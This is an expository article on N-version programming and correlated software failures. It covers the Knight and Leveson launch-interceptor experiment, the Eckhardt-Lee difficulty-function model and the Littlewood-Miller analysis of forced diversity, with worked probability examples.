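# Correlated failures in N-version programming and the limits of voting among programs

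## Voting among programs and the assumption it rests on

N-version programming is a method for making software more reliable by writing it more than once. N programmers or teams each write a complete program from the same specification without consulting one another. All N programs run side by side on the same inputs, and a small component called the voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority answer. If one program contains a mistake, the others outvote it. The method works only to the extent that separately written programs fail on different inputs, and engineers have argued since the 1980s about how far this is true.

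### From triplicated hardware to separate authors

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, began work on the idea in early 1975 under the name "redundant programming". He and Liming Chen published it as N-version programming in 1977 and 1978. In a short history of the field, Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Dionysius Lardner's writing on Charles Babbage's calculating engines. Lardner advised in 1834 that separate and independent "computers" (then people) should carry out the same computation, preferably by different methods.

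The immediate model for voting among programs was hardware. Engineers who could not risk a breakdown would install three identical units and take a majority vote, an arrangement known as triple modular redundancy. When one unit burns out, the other two carry on. This works because physical damage occurs more or less at random, so the failure of a component in one unit is little evidence that the other units will fail.

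A programming mistake behaves differently. It does not develop with age. It sits in the text from the day somebody wrote it, and it produces the same wrong output whenever the same input arrives in the same circumstances. Three copies of one program would therefore fail in unison, and the voter would see perfect agreement. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, draws the consequence: since copying a program also copies its undiscovered mistakes, each member of the set needs its own separate development. (Hardware has the same weakness when the mistake lies in the design. One aircraft crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.)

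The programming teams share only the specification, so an error or ambiguity in it can reach every program. Avizienis wanted it to state completely what the software must do and to leave out, as far as possible, how to do it. The teams were also to use different algorithms, programming languages and tools where practical. The voter can be simple because it needs only a rule for comparing outputs, with some tolerance for small numerical differences, and the same rule can serve many applications. Brian Randell's recovery blocks, a rival scheme from the 1970s, run one program, check its result with a test written for that particular task, and fall back on a second program if the result fails. N-version programming doesn't need a test for each task, but its voter cannot recognise a wrong answer that most of the programs share.

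### Faults, failures and votes

The dispute over the method depends on three terms that are easy to confuse. A *version* is one of several programs written separately to the same specification. A *fault* is a mistake in a version's code. A *failure* is a wrong output, or a crash, on a particular input. A version can contain a fault for years without failing if it never receives an input that exposes the fault.

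Suppose a specification asks for the number of days in a given year. Every fourth year is a leap year, except for years ending in 00 that are not divisible by 400. So 1900 had 365 days and 2000 had 366. Here are four hypothetical versions of the program.

| Version | Fault | Output for 1900 | Output for 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 365 | 366 |
| B | makes every fourth year a leap year | 366 (wrong) | 366 |
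| C | treats a year ending in 00 as a missing entry | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| D | never makes a year ending in 00 a leap year | 365 | 365 (wrong) |

Suppose A, B and C run together. For the year 2000, the voter receives 366, 366 and 0, and the majority masks C's failure. For 1900, it receives 365, 366 and 0. B and C have failed on the same input, which is a *coincident failure*, but their answers differ, so there is no majority. The voter detects the error but cannot select an answer.

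If another version with B's fault replaces C, the voter receives 365, 366 and 366 for 1900 and passes on 366 with no sign of an error. This is an *identical wrong output*, the kind of coincident failure that causes a voter to select a wrong result.

The table also shows that the number of similar faults is a poor guide to the number of coincident failures. B and D both mishandle the century rule but never fail on the same year, while B and C have unrelated faults and both fail on 1900. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), report that faults in seemingly unrelated places also caused real programs to fail on the same inputs.

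Researchers disagreed about whether the lack of a majority should count against N-version programming. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, held that an N-version system produces a wrong result only when similar errors coincide, so a three-way disagreement does not count as one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no output when somebody needs one has failed by any ordinary definition. They argued that if giving no output were acceptable, one could make any program as reliable as one liked by having it abort on every run. They are right about a system that has to keep running, such as a flight control computer with no backup, but Joseph's narrower count fits a system that can stop safely.

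### The arithmetic of three versions

Two versions of a program have *failure independence* if learning that one fails on an input does not change the probability that the other fails on it.

Let each of three versions fail on a randomly chosen input with probability p, and let the failures be independent. The majority fails when at least two versions fail. There are three ways to pick the two that fail while the third succeeds, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. Adding these gives

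P(majority fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.01, the three-version system fails with probability 0.000298, or on about 3 inputs in 10,000. That is about 34 times less often than any single version. The gain grows as the versions improve. With p = 0.001, the system fails on about 3 inputs in a million, which is more than 300 times less often than a single version. At p = 0.5 voting gives no gain, and above 0.5 the system fails more often than a single version. Adding versions also helps as long as p is small. Five versions with p = 0.01 lose their majority on about 1 input in 100,000.

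The formula counts every case in which two or more versions fail, whether or not their wrong outputs match, so it gives an upper limit on how often the voter delivers a wrong answer. The true figure could be much lower for outputs with many possible values. For a yes-or-no output, it equals the limit because two wrong answers always match.

All of this depends on multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. Suppose instead that once one version has failed on an input, each of the others has a 0.1 chance of failing on it too, rather than 0.01. Each pair then fails together on 1 input in 1,000, ten times as often as before. The three-version system fails on between 1 and 3 inputs in 1,000, depending on how often all three fail at once, and the 34-fold gain shrinks to between threefold and tenfold. Voting still helps in this example,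 but the formula understates the system's failure rate by a factor of at least three.

### Three uses for several versions

Masking failures by majority vote, the use described so far, takes at least three versions. It suits systems that must go on delivering answers.

When two versions disagree, at least one has failed, but there is no majority to indicate which. Engineers still build pairs, and often analyse a pair as a *1-out-of-2 system*, which counts as failing only when both versions fail on the same input. Under independence, this happens with probability p², or 1 input in 10,000 when p = 0.01. That is about a third of the failure probability for three versions and a vote. Bishop, in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, makes a similar comparison for whole programs instead of single inputs. If each version has a 90% chance of being fault-free, 97% of triples have a fault-free majority,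 while 99% of pairs have at least one fault-free member.

The better figure for pairs holds only if something outside the pair shows which output is right, or if the system has a safe state to fall back on when the two disagree. The early applications had such a state. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a fixed delay and backup procedures took over. Swedish State Railways used paired programs for signals and points around Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the signals red.

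This kind of safety sacrifices some availability. A pair stops whenever exactly one version fails, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p) if failures are independent. With p = 0.01, the pair halts on about 2 inputs in 100, twice as often as a single version would fail. On a railway, these halts delay trains, which is usually acceptable, but they would be unacceptable in an aircraft control with no backup.

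The third use is in testing, before the software enters service. A tester needs an *oracle*, which decides whether a program's output is correct, but working out the right outputs by hand is slow and expensive for complicated real-time software. *Comparison testing* (also called back-to-back testing) avoids this work by running two or more versions on many inputs and treating agreement as evidence of correctness, so people need to examine only the disagreements. Babbage described much the same plan in 1837. He would arrange a complicated formula in two distinct ways, prepare a set of cards for each, and trust the results if they agreed.

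Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes comparison testing as a common reason given for writing safety-critical software twice. It is also the use of multiple versions most vulnerable to identical wrong outputs, because the tester records each one as a pass and the shared mistake goes into service undetected.

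### The case its proponents made

Avizienis was thinking of software for airliners, nuclear plants, hospitals and missile warning, where a wrong output that looks reasonable can kill people. Testing and proof remove many faults, but he did not believe they could remove enough, and he saw fault-tolerant software as the only way to go further. Unlike testing, it offered a guarantee that service would continue despite any fault confined to a single version, even one nobody had suspected. He thought this might be reason enough to adopt the method for life-critical systems. He also saw some protection against sabotage, since an attacker would have to hide the same trap in most of the versions.

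The obvious objection was that N versions cost roughly N times as much to write as one. Avizienis expected to recover part of the money through faster release and lower spending on verification and validation, the checking that takes up much of the budget for critical software. Buyers could also obtain versions from small firms in scattered locations, which would increase competition. In 1984 he had gone further and suggested that combining versions that had skipped verification and validation might both cut costs and raise reliability. Knight and Leveson describe one proposal under which elaborate development procedures would become unnecessary and hobbyist programmers could supply the versions by mail order.

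The formula for three versions shows why this was a serious proposal. Reducing a single program's failure rate from 1 in 100 inputs to 3 in 10,000 can take a great deal of testing. If failures are independent, three programs that each fail on 1 in 100 inputs can reach the same rate with a voter and no further testing.

The expense of writing several versions mostly confined N-version programming to safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that large language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. This removes the objection about cost, but it does not make the versions' failures independent.

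The proponents stated their assumption more loosely than the arithmetic requires. Chen and Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" was that separate programming efforts would greatly reduce the probability of identical faults in two or more versions. Bishop distinguishes this modest assumption, that separate development makes coincident failures less likely, from the much stronger one that failures are independent. The formula could be badly wrong even if the modest assumption were true. The modest assumption is also hard to refute because "greatly reduce" is not a specific amount, and Knight and Leveson complained that such phrases could not be tested. They chose independence for their experiment because it could be tested and some practitioners were already relying on it.

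## The 1986 experiment of Knight and Leveson

John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, designed their experiment to test the hypothesis that separately written versions of a program fail independently. There were already reasons to doubt it. John Kelly and Avizienis had found 21 related faults in one set of programs, and another researcher had reported common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe. But Knight and Leveson pointed out that none of the earlier projects had been designed to allow a statistical test. In two of those projects, the researchers took agreement between two versions as proof that the output was right and never checked it any other way, so they could not have detected two versions producing the same wrong output.

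### The task and the programmers

Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each wrote a version of the same program. They came from graduate and final-year computer science classes. Their task was the launch interceptor problem, a simplified piece of an anti-missile system that originated at an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and a long list of parameters. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

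To reach that decision, the program first checks fifteen geometric conditions. One condition holds if two consecutive points lie further apart than a given length. Another depends on whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The program then combines the fifteen answers in pairs, using "and" or "or" as specified in another part of the input, and fills a 15-by-15 table with the results. It derives a single yes-or-no launch decision from that table. The program therefore produces 15 + 225 + 1 = 241 true-or-false values for every input.

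Only the launch decision would matter in service. Knight and Leveson nevertheless counted a version as failing if any of the 241 values was wrong, or if the program crashed. This is a strict standard, and the failure counts include cases in which the launch decision itself was correct. (After a complaint that voting on all the values as one block was extreme, Knight and Leveson repeated the voting value by value and got identical results.)

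The Research Triangle Institute had found ambiguities in the specification while using it in an earlier study with three versions, and Knight and Leveson removed them. An ambiguous specification could have misled many students in the same way, and the experiment would then have measured the quality of the specification. The institute had also had trouble with rounding, since two correct programs can do the same calculation in a different order and get slightly different numbers. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student a function that compared real numbers to a limited precision, and told them to use it for all such comparisons.

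The students worked alone, in Pascal, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. They sent questions by email, and the answer went to everyone only if the question exposed a general flaw in the specification. They were free to consult geometry textbooks and even mathematicians, on the reasoning that two competing companies might also use the same book. The experiment did not prescribe a development method. On average the students recorded about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 debugging it.

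Most of the programmers were inexperienced. Twenty-one had programmed for less than a year outside their degree courses, and two for more than five years. When Knight and Leveson asked them to estimate the reliability of their own programs, their answers ranged from 0.75 to 1.0, and most of the programs proved more reliable than their writers had estimated.

### From fifteen samples to a million inputs

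Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. Before entering the experiment, each finished program had to pass an *acceptance test* of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of inputs for each program. If all 27 programs had been tested on the same set, any common fault it exposed would have been removed from every version.

A test of this size catches only the more frequent failures. If its inputs resembled the later ones, a version that fails on 1 input in 1,000 would have had an 82% chance of passing, because 0.999²⁰⁰ is about 0.82. In 1986, Knight and Leveson defended 200 inputs as a realistic amount of testing for software of this kind, because each input represented an unusual radar event and such events are expensive to stage. In their 1990 reply to critics, they describe the test more modestly, as a way to check that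 the versions were usable while the students were still available, and say that they kept it small on purpose. Few programs failed it.

Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. The inputs followed a pattern that people at Boeing considered realistic for this application. If the program ran once a second and something unusual appeared on the radar every ten minutes, a million unusual events would amount to about twenty years of use.

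The oracle was a twenty-eighth program that Knight and Leveson called the gold program. The Research Triangle Institute had written it in FORTRAN and run it on several million inputs, and the Virginia group translated it into Pascal and then reviewed it closely. It might still have contained a mistake that all the versions shared. The experiment would not have recorded such a mistake, but the omission would only have hidden coincident failures, so it could not have created the result.

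It is harder to rule out that sound programs were wrongly counted as failing. In ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994), Douglas Hoover and Daryl McCullough objected that a sound program can disagree with the gold program on a borderline input only because it rounds differently, and that programs using the same alternative formula would then appear to fail together.

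### How many failures coincided

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Of the 27, six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million inputs, and the average program failed on about 700. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656, just under 1%.

Yet two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs. The table compares the observed counts with the counts expected if each version had its observed failure rate but the versions failed independently. The expected counts and the first two observed counts are calculated from the published figures.

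| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 983,539 | 981,165 |
| exactly one | 15,206 | 18,708 |
| exactly two | 551 | 126 |
| three or more | 704 | 0.5 |

The more versions that failed together, the further the count exceeded what would be expected if failures were independent. Two versions failed on the same input about four times as often as expected. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with an expected count of about half an input for the whole run. Of these 704 inputs, 343 made three versions fail, 242 made four fail, and two made eight fail.

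Most inputs that caused a failure still did so in only one version. About one failure in five happened on an input that also made another version fail. If the versions had failed independently, it would have been about one in 75. No input made more than eight versions fail, so a vote among all 27 would have given the right answer every time, although nobody proposes to build a system with that many versions.

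### The test of independence

Knight and Leveson turned this comparison into a formal test. They began with the failure probability of each version, estimated as its number of failures divided by one million. Call these p₁ to p₂₇. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is the product of their chances of success:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

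For version 1 to be the only one that fails, its factor (1 − p₁) in that product has to give way to p₁, which yields P₀ × p₁/(1 − p₁). Adding the corresponding terms for all the versions gives the probability that exactly one fails:

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

Whatever remains is the probability that two or more fail:

P₂₊ = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

With the published failure counts, P₀ is 0.981165 and P₁ is 0.018708, which leaves about 0.000127 for P₂₊. A million inputs should therefore produce about 127 coincident failures.

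The number would vary from run to run by chance. Each input either produces a coincident failure or doesn't, so under independence the total, K, follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For n inputs its standard deviation is √(nP₂₊(1 − P₂₊)), which here comes to about 11.3. The test statistic z measures how many standard deviations separate the observed total from the expected one:

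z = (K − nP₂₊) / √(nP₂₊(1 − P₂₊)) = (1,255 − 127) / 11.3 ≈ 100.

Knight and Leveson reported a z of 100.51, which corresponds to an expected total of 126; the published counts give 100.2. The difference doesn't matter, because both values are far above 2.33, the threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level. If the versions had failed independently, z would have exceeded that threshold in only one of a hundred such experiments.

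The large value of z partly reflects the number of inputs. With a million inputs, even a mild departure from independence would have been detectable, and 160 coincident failures would have given a z of about 3. The ratio of observed to predicted coincident failures is more informative, at about ten (1,255 to 127).

The model also treats a version's chance of failing as the same on every input. Knight and Leveson thought this reasonable because they drew the inputs at random and knew nothing beforehand about where the faults lay. They concluded that the only doubtful assumption in the model was independence.

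### Which versions failed together

To check whether the coincident failures came from students who had taken the same classes, Knight and Leveson paired each Virginia version with each Irvine version and counted the inputs on which both failed. Some of the pairings are listed below. The expected number of shared failures is the product of the two versions' failure counts divided by one million.

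| Virginia version (failures) | Irvine version (failures) | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (323) | 20 (936) | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 (2,297) | 20 (936) | 2.1 | 325 |
| 7 (71) | 14 (1,368) | 0.1 | 71 |
| 6 (1,149) | 22 (9,656) | 11.1 | 15 |
| 3 (2,297) | 24 (260) | 0.6 | 0 |

Versions 8 and 20 are the starkest case. The programmers who wrote them attended universities on opposite sides of the country, and if the two programs failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input in the entire run. But version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed. Version 20's overall failure rate of about 1 input in 1,000 therefore greatly understates how often it fails when version 8 does.

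The dependence varied widely between pairs. In 90 of the cross-university pairs, both versions failed at least once, but in 54 of those they never failed together. Versions 6 and 22 were both among the worst in the experiment, yet they failed together only slightly more often than expected by chance. Much of the overlap between universities involved versions 3 and 8, both from Virginia, which shared failures with many of the same Irvine programs. The average excess of ten to one therefore includes pairs that failed almost independently and pairs that failed together almost as often as identical programs would.

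If versions 3, 8 and 20 had been chosen for a three-way vote and had failed independently, two or more of them would have failed together on about 3 of the million inputs, whereas version 8, the best of the three, failed on 323. The published overlaps nearly determine the actual number. Version 20 failed whenever version 8 did, so the vote would have had no correct majority on any of those 323 inputs, nor on the 325 inputs where versions 3 and 20 failed together. Some inputs belong to both groups, but the published table does not show how many because it omits pairs of versions from the same university.

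The total is between 325, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 648, if they do not overlap at all. Version 25 failed 97 times, 94 of them together with version 3 and 94 together with version 8, so all three must have failed together on at least 91 inputs. This lowers the upper limit to 557. The voting system would thus have lost its correct majority on between 325 and 557 inputs, at least a hundred times the number expected if the versions failed independently.

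This trio, voting together, would have done slightly worse than version 8 alone but better than the average of its three members, which was 1,185 failures. An engineer who could not tell in advance which version was best would therefore have gained something from the vote. The trio is also about as bad as any that can be formed from the published table, and the typical gain from voting among these 27 versions was larger.

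The voter might have detected the failures on some of these inputs. The counts include all coincident failures, and two versions that fail on the same input may get different values wrong among the 241. But when both get the same true-or-false value wrong, they give the same incorrect answer for it.

### The faults behind the failures

The versions contained 45 faults in all. Knight and Leveson counted a mistake twice if a student repeated it in two similar launch conditions. Version 26 had the most faults, with seven, but version 22, with three, failed nearly eleven times as often.

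Some obvious mistakes survived the acceptance test because few inputs exposed them. In one version, a function did not set its return value on one path, so it returned whatever was in that part of memory. This fault caused only 607 failures. In another version, the student typed y[i] instead of y[j] when passing the coordinates of three points to a function, which gave the second point the y-coordinate of the first. That fault caused 1,297 failures. Several versions had array-index errors, but Knight and Leveson classed these faults as unrelated.

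About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Most of these shared faults were more obscure, and Knight and Leveson described two of them.

Four students compared angles by comparing their cosines. This works in exact arithmetic because a larger angle between 0 and 180 degrees always has a smaller cosine. It can fail in limited precision because the cosine barely changes near either end of that range. An angle of 0.1 degrees is 0.00175 radians, which a comparison to five decimal places distinguishes from zero, but its cosine is 0.9999985, which the same comparison would treat as equal to 1, the cosine of zero. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

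ORA doubted that this was a fault, since the usual formula for an angle between points produces the cosine first. But dropping it from the list would remove only the eight coincidences it caused among those four versions, out of a total of 1,255.

The second shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can check for this by measuring the angle at one of the points between the directions to the other two. The angle is zero if the other two lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if they lie in opposite directions. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another, because the surrounding algorithms were different. The first version failed on all 37 of the inputs on which the second failed.

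A shared misunderstanding led to only eight coincident failures among four versions in one case, and to complete overlap in the other. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line mistake to a poor understanding of geometry. They blamed neither on the specification.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced each version's failures to the faults that caused them. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, versions with apparently different errors still failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. The researchers attributed this to special cases among the inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once.

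Knight and Leveson said that these coincidences had puzzled them at first. They came to think that the failures coincided because of what the programs had to compute for a particular input, and that the wording of the faulty code mattered little.

Programs with different faults can fail on the same input. Suppose two radar echoes fall on exactly the same spot. One program computes an angle with a formula that divides by the distance between them, which is zero. Another handles angles correctly but finds the radius of a circle through these two points and a third by dividing by the area of their triangle, which is also zero. The faults are in different launch conditions and have nothing in common in the code. Both programs fail because coincident points need special handling in many geometric calculations.

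Some measurements of single faults fit this picture. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, describes how he and Paul Ammann mapped the inputs on which individual faults from the experiment cause failures. They varied two coordinates of a failing input over a fine grid, held the rest fixed, and marked each point where the program gave a wrong output. At the resolution they used, the failures formed patches with no correct outputs inside the boundary. The patches varied greatly in size. On a radar field 80 units wide, a grid spacing of 0.2 was fine enough to show the shape for one fault, while another needed a spacing of 0.000001. Two versions fail together where their patches overlap, which can happen even when the faults are different.

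Brilliant and colleagues also concluded that minor differences in the software development environment would probably not reduce correlated failures much. If the cause lies in the problem and its special cases, changes in working conditions should leave it largely in place. However, they inferred this from the faults they examined and did not compare groups of programmers using different development methods. That comparison would have answered the critics who blamed the students' methods for the result.

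### What Knight and Leveson claimed

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the launch interceptor problem. They said they did not know whether it would extend to other programs and that further experiments would have to settle this. Most of the difficult work in the problem is geometry on real numbers, with frequent rounding and special cases, and the difficulties in another kind of task might be distributed differently. An earlier study by Nagel and Skrivan, from which the specification came, also found that very few mistakes caused most of the failures. According to Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026), one coding mistake accounted for about 80% of the wrong outputs in that study and a second for about 16%.

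The programs were small, from 327 to 1,004 lines by the 1986 count. Many faults in large systems arise where components meet, and an experiment of this size could not reveal them. Knight and Leveson replied that few projects could afford to write an entire large system two or three times. They said engineers would more likely isolate and duplicate only the most critical functions, in which case a small program was a realistic test.

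Knight and Leveson also conceded that professional programmers would have been preferable to students but would have cost far too much. They cited a few individual cases against the suspicion that only novices make the same mistakes as one another. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a version that shared several faults with other programs. This is weak evidence about professionals in general, but it shows that a programmer with long experience can still make the same mistakes as others.

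Knight and Leveson also did not claim to know why so many of the surviving faults were shared. Certain parts of a problem may lead different people into the same error. Or programmers may make plenty of individual errors too, but the compiler and ordinary debugging catch most of those and leave the common misconceptions behind. If the second explanation is right, testing the versions more thoroughly before combining them might raise the shared proportion of the faults that remain. Deciding between the two explanations would require a record of the mistakes that the students corrected before they submitted their programs.

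Knight and Leveson said that an N-version system might be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, and that more versions might make up the difference if engineers used a model that allowed for coincident failures. They did not say that the method fails to work or that nobody should use it. The 1986 paper advised against using it in life-critical systems until further evidence was available. The passage as they quoted it in 1990 limits this advice to cases where the reliability analysis had assumed independence.

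Knight and Leveson also suggested that software engineers learn from hardware designers, who look for how redundant components could fail together and then change the designs to prevent it. They thought software might need an equivalent technique, since having programmers work separately had not been enough to keep the programs in this experiment from failing together.

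## Why programs written separately still fail on the same inputs

A year before Knight and Leveson published their results, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, explained mathematically why such results were likely. Their paper, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, begins with the idea that some inputs are harder to handle than others. If most programmers would get a certain input wrong, two programmers who have never met will probably both get it wrong, even if they make different mistakes in the code.

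### The difficulty of an input

A team could write many different programs to a given specification, each with some probability. For any input x, the *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a version drawn at random according to these probabilities fails on x. If θ(x) is 0.3, about three teams in ten would deliver a program that gets x wrong. The definition doesn't require listing all the possible programs, which would be impossible.

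*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates the definition with a toy example that has five possible inputs and four possible programs. In the example, a team writes program Q with probability 0.1, R with probability 0.2, S with probability 0.4 and T with probability 0.3.

| Input | How often it occurs | Programs that fail on it | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
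| 1 | 99% | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | Q | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | R, S | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | Q, R, S | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | T | 0.3 |

A single version's failure probability is the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. This average, written E[θ], is 0.0058 here.

If two teams each write a version without influencing each other, both versions fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over the inputs gives E[θ²], which is 0.0037. If we assumed the failures were independent, we would square the average of θ instead and get 0.000034, which is about 110 times too low.

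The gap between the two figures is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. By definition, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability (E[θ])². The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only when θ is the same on every input that occurs. Separately drawn versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, and pointed out that anyone who multiplies the versions' failure probabilities implicitly assumes it.

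More reliable versions can be further from independence. Suppose θ is 0.4 on half of the inputs and 0.6 on the other half. Each version fails half the time, and two versions fail together with probability 0.26, close to the 0.25 that independence predicts. The versions in the five-input example fail on fewer than 1 input in 100, but they fail together 110 times as often as independence predicts.

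### Independent authors, dependent failures

Butler and Finelli (1991) point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that "independent programming" describes how people work and does not mean that their errors show up independently. People who argued for N-version programming often inferred that the programs would fail independently because the teams worked independently.

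Eckhardt and Lee assume that the versions are written completely independently, so on any given input, one version's failure doesn't change the probability that another will fail. But nobody knows beforehand how hard the next input will be. If one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. Similarly, if two students sit an exam in separate rooms and one gets question 7 wrong, it becomes more likely that the other did too, because question 7 is probably difficult.

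Dividing the joint probability by E[θ] shows how strong this evidence is:

P(second fails, given that the first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

In the five-input example, a version fails on about 6 inputs in 1,000 overall, but on 64% of the inputs on which another version fails.

Inputs can vary in difficulty even if the programmers' mistakes have nothing in common. Bishop describes a case from the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a simple nuclear reactor protection program. One output was the logical "or" of several conditions, so a wrong value for one condition could change the output only when all the others were false.

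When a program outputs true if any of several conditions is true, an error in evaluating one condition changes the output only if the others are all false. Suppose the others are all false on a share s of the inputs, and two programs evaluate the one condition wrongly with probabilities a and b, independently of each other and of the other conditions. Their outputs are then wrong with probabilities a × s and b × s, but both are wrong together with probability a × b × s, which is 1/s times the product of the two output failure rates. If s is 0.1, the programs fail together ten times as often as they would if their output failures were independent, although their internal errors are independent.

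The launch interceptor problem also contains many "or" operations. Bishop reports an analysis in which this kind of masking could multiply the problem's coincident failures by ten or even a hundred, and suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case in this respect. If so, versions of a mostly arithmetic program might show less dependence, but the dependence would disappear only if all inputs were equally hard.

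### What happens as voters are added

For a majority vote among three versions, the earlier formula 3p² − 2p³ still holds on each separate input, with θ(x) in place of p. The system's failure probability is the average of the result over all inputs. For any odd number N of versions, it is

P(majority fails) = E[Σ C(N, k) θᵏ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ],

where k runs from (N + 1)/2 to N and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k versions fail.

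Suppose θ is 0.6 on 1% of inputs, the hard ones, and 0.001 on the rest. A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.0070. With three versions, the majority fails on a hard input with probability 3(0.6)² − 2(0.6)³ = 0.648. Hard inputs therefore contribute 0.00648 to the majority's overall failure probability, while easy inputs contribute about 0.000003.

| Number of versions | Probability that the majority fails | Prediction under independence |
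|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0070 | 0.0070 |
| 3 | 0.0065 | 0.00015 |
| 5 | 0.0068 | 0.0000034 |
| 7 | 0.0071 | 0.00000008 |
| 21 | 0.0083 | practically 0 |
| limit | 0.0100 | 0 |

Three versions are slightly better than one, five are worse than three, and seven are worse than one. Adding voters makes the majority of the sample more likely to match the majority of all possible versions. That helps on inputs most versions get right, but makes a wrong result more likely on inputs most versions get wrong. As N grows, the failure probability approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all possible versions fail (θ > 1/2), plus half the share on which exactly half fail (θ = 1/2).

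Eckhardt and Lee regarded a similar example, with θ at 0.6 on some inputs and zero elsewhere, as perhaps highly unlikely. The 1986 experiment showed no sign of such inputs, since none made more than 8 of the 27 versions fail. If θ never exceeds one half, voting is on average at least as good as using a single version, and adding voters never makes it worse.

The gains can still be far smaller than they would be if versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a distribution whose shape they considered reasonable, in which no version fails on about 99% of inputs and θ is at most 0.1 on the rest. Using five versions reduced the failure probability about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred thousandfold under independence. Seventeen versions were needed to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough under independence.

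This limit applies to majority voting. A system that fails only when all n of its versions fail has failure probability E[θⁿ], which falls as n grows unless there are inputs on which every possible version fails. In the example with 1% hard inputs, a 1-out-of-2 system fails with probability 0.0036 and a 1-out-of-10 system with probability 0.00006. But such a system needs a safe state or an outside way to tell which answer is right.

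### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee describe teams that all draw from the same collection of possible programs, so their versions differ only by chance. *Forced diversity* means deliberately making the versions differ, for instance by requiring each team to use a different programming language or testing method. Airbus did this for the flight control software of the A320.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this practice. Each development method has its own difficulty function, because the method affects which programs a team is likely to write. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, both fail on input x with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaged over the inputs, this is

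P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is positive if the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In a hypothetical example, the inputs fall into two equal blocks. Method A performs poorly on block 1, and method B on block 2.

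| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| θA | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| θB | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| θA × θB | 0.000019 | 0.000019 | 0.000019 |

If the two versions in the mixed pair failed independently, they would fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. They fail together with probability 0.000019, about a fifth as often, so the covariance is −0.000081. Two versions written with method A would fail together with probability 0.000181, nearly ten times as often as the mixed pair.

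Opposite weaknesses alone don't guarantee this result. Suppose the two blocks make up only a tenth of all inputs, and no version from either method fails on the rest. Each version now fails with probability 0.001, so independence predicts that both fail with probability 0.000001. The actual probability is 0.0000019, so the covariance is positive even though the methods' weaknesses are the same as before. Most inputs are easy under both methods, so when one version fails, the input must be among the harder ones, where the other version is more likely than average to fail too. The mixed pair still fails together nearly ten times less often than two versions from method A, but no longer less often than independence predicts.

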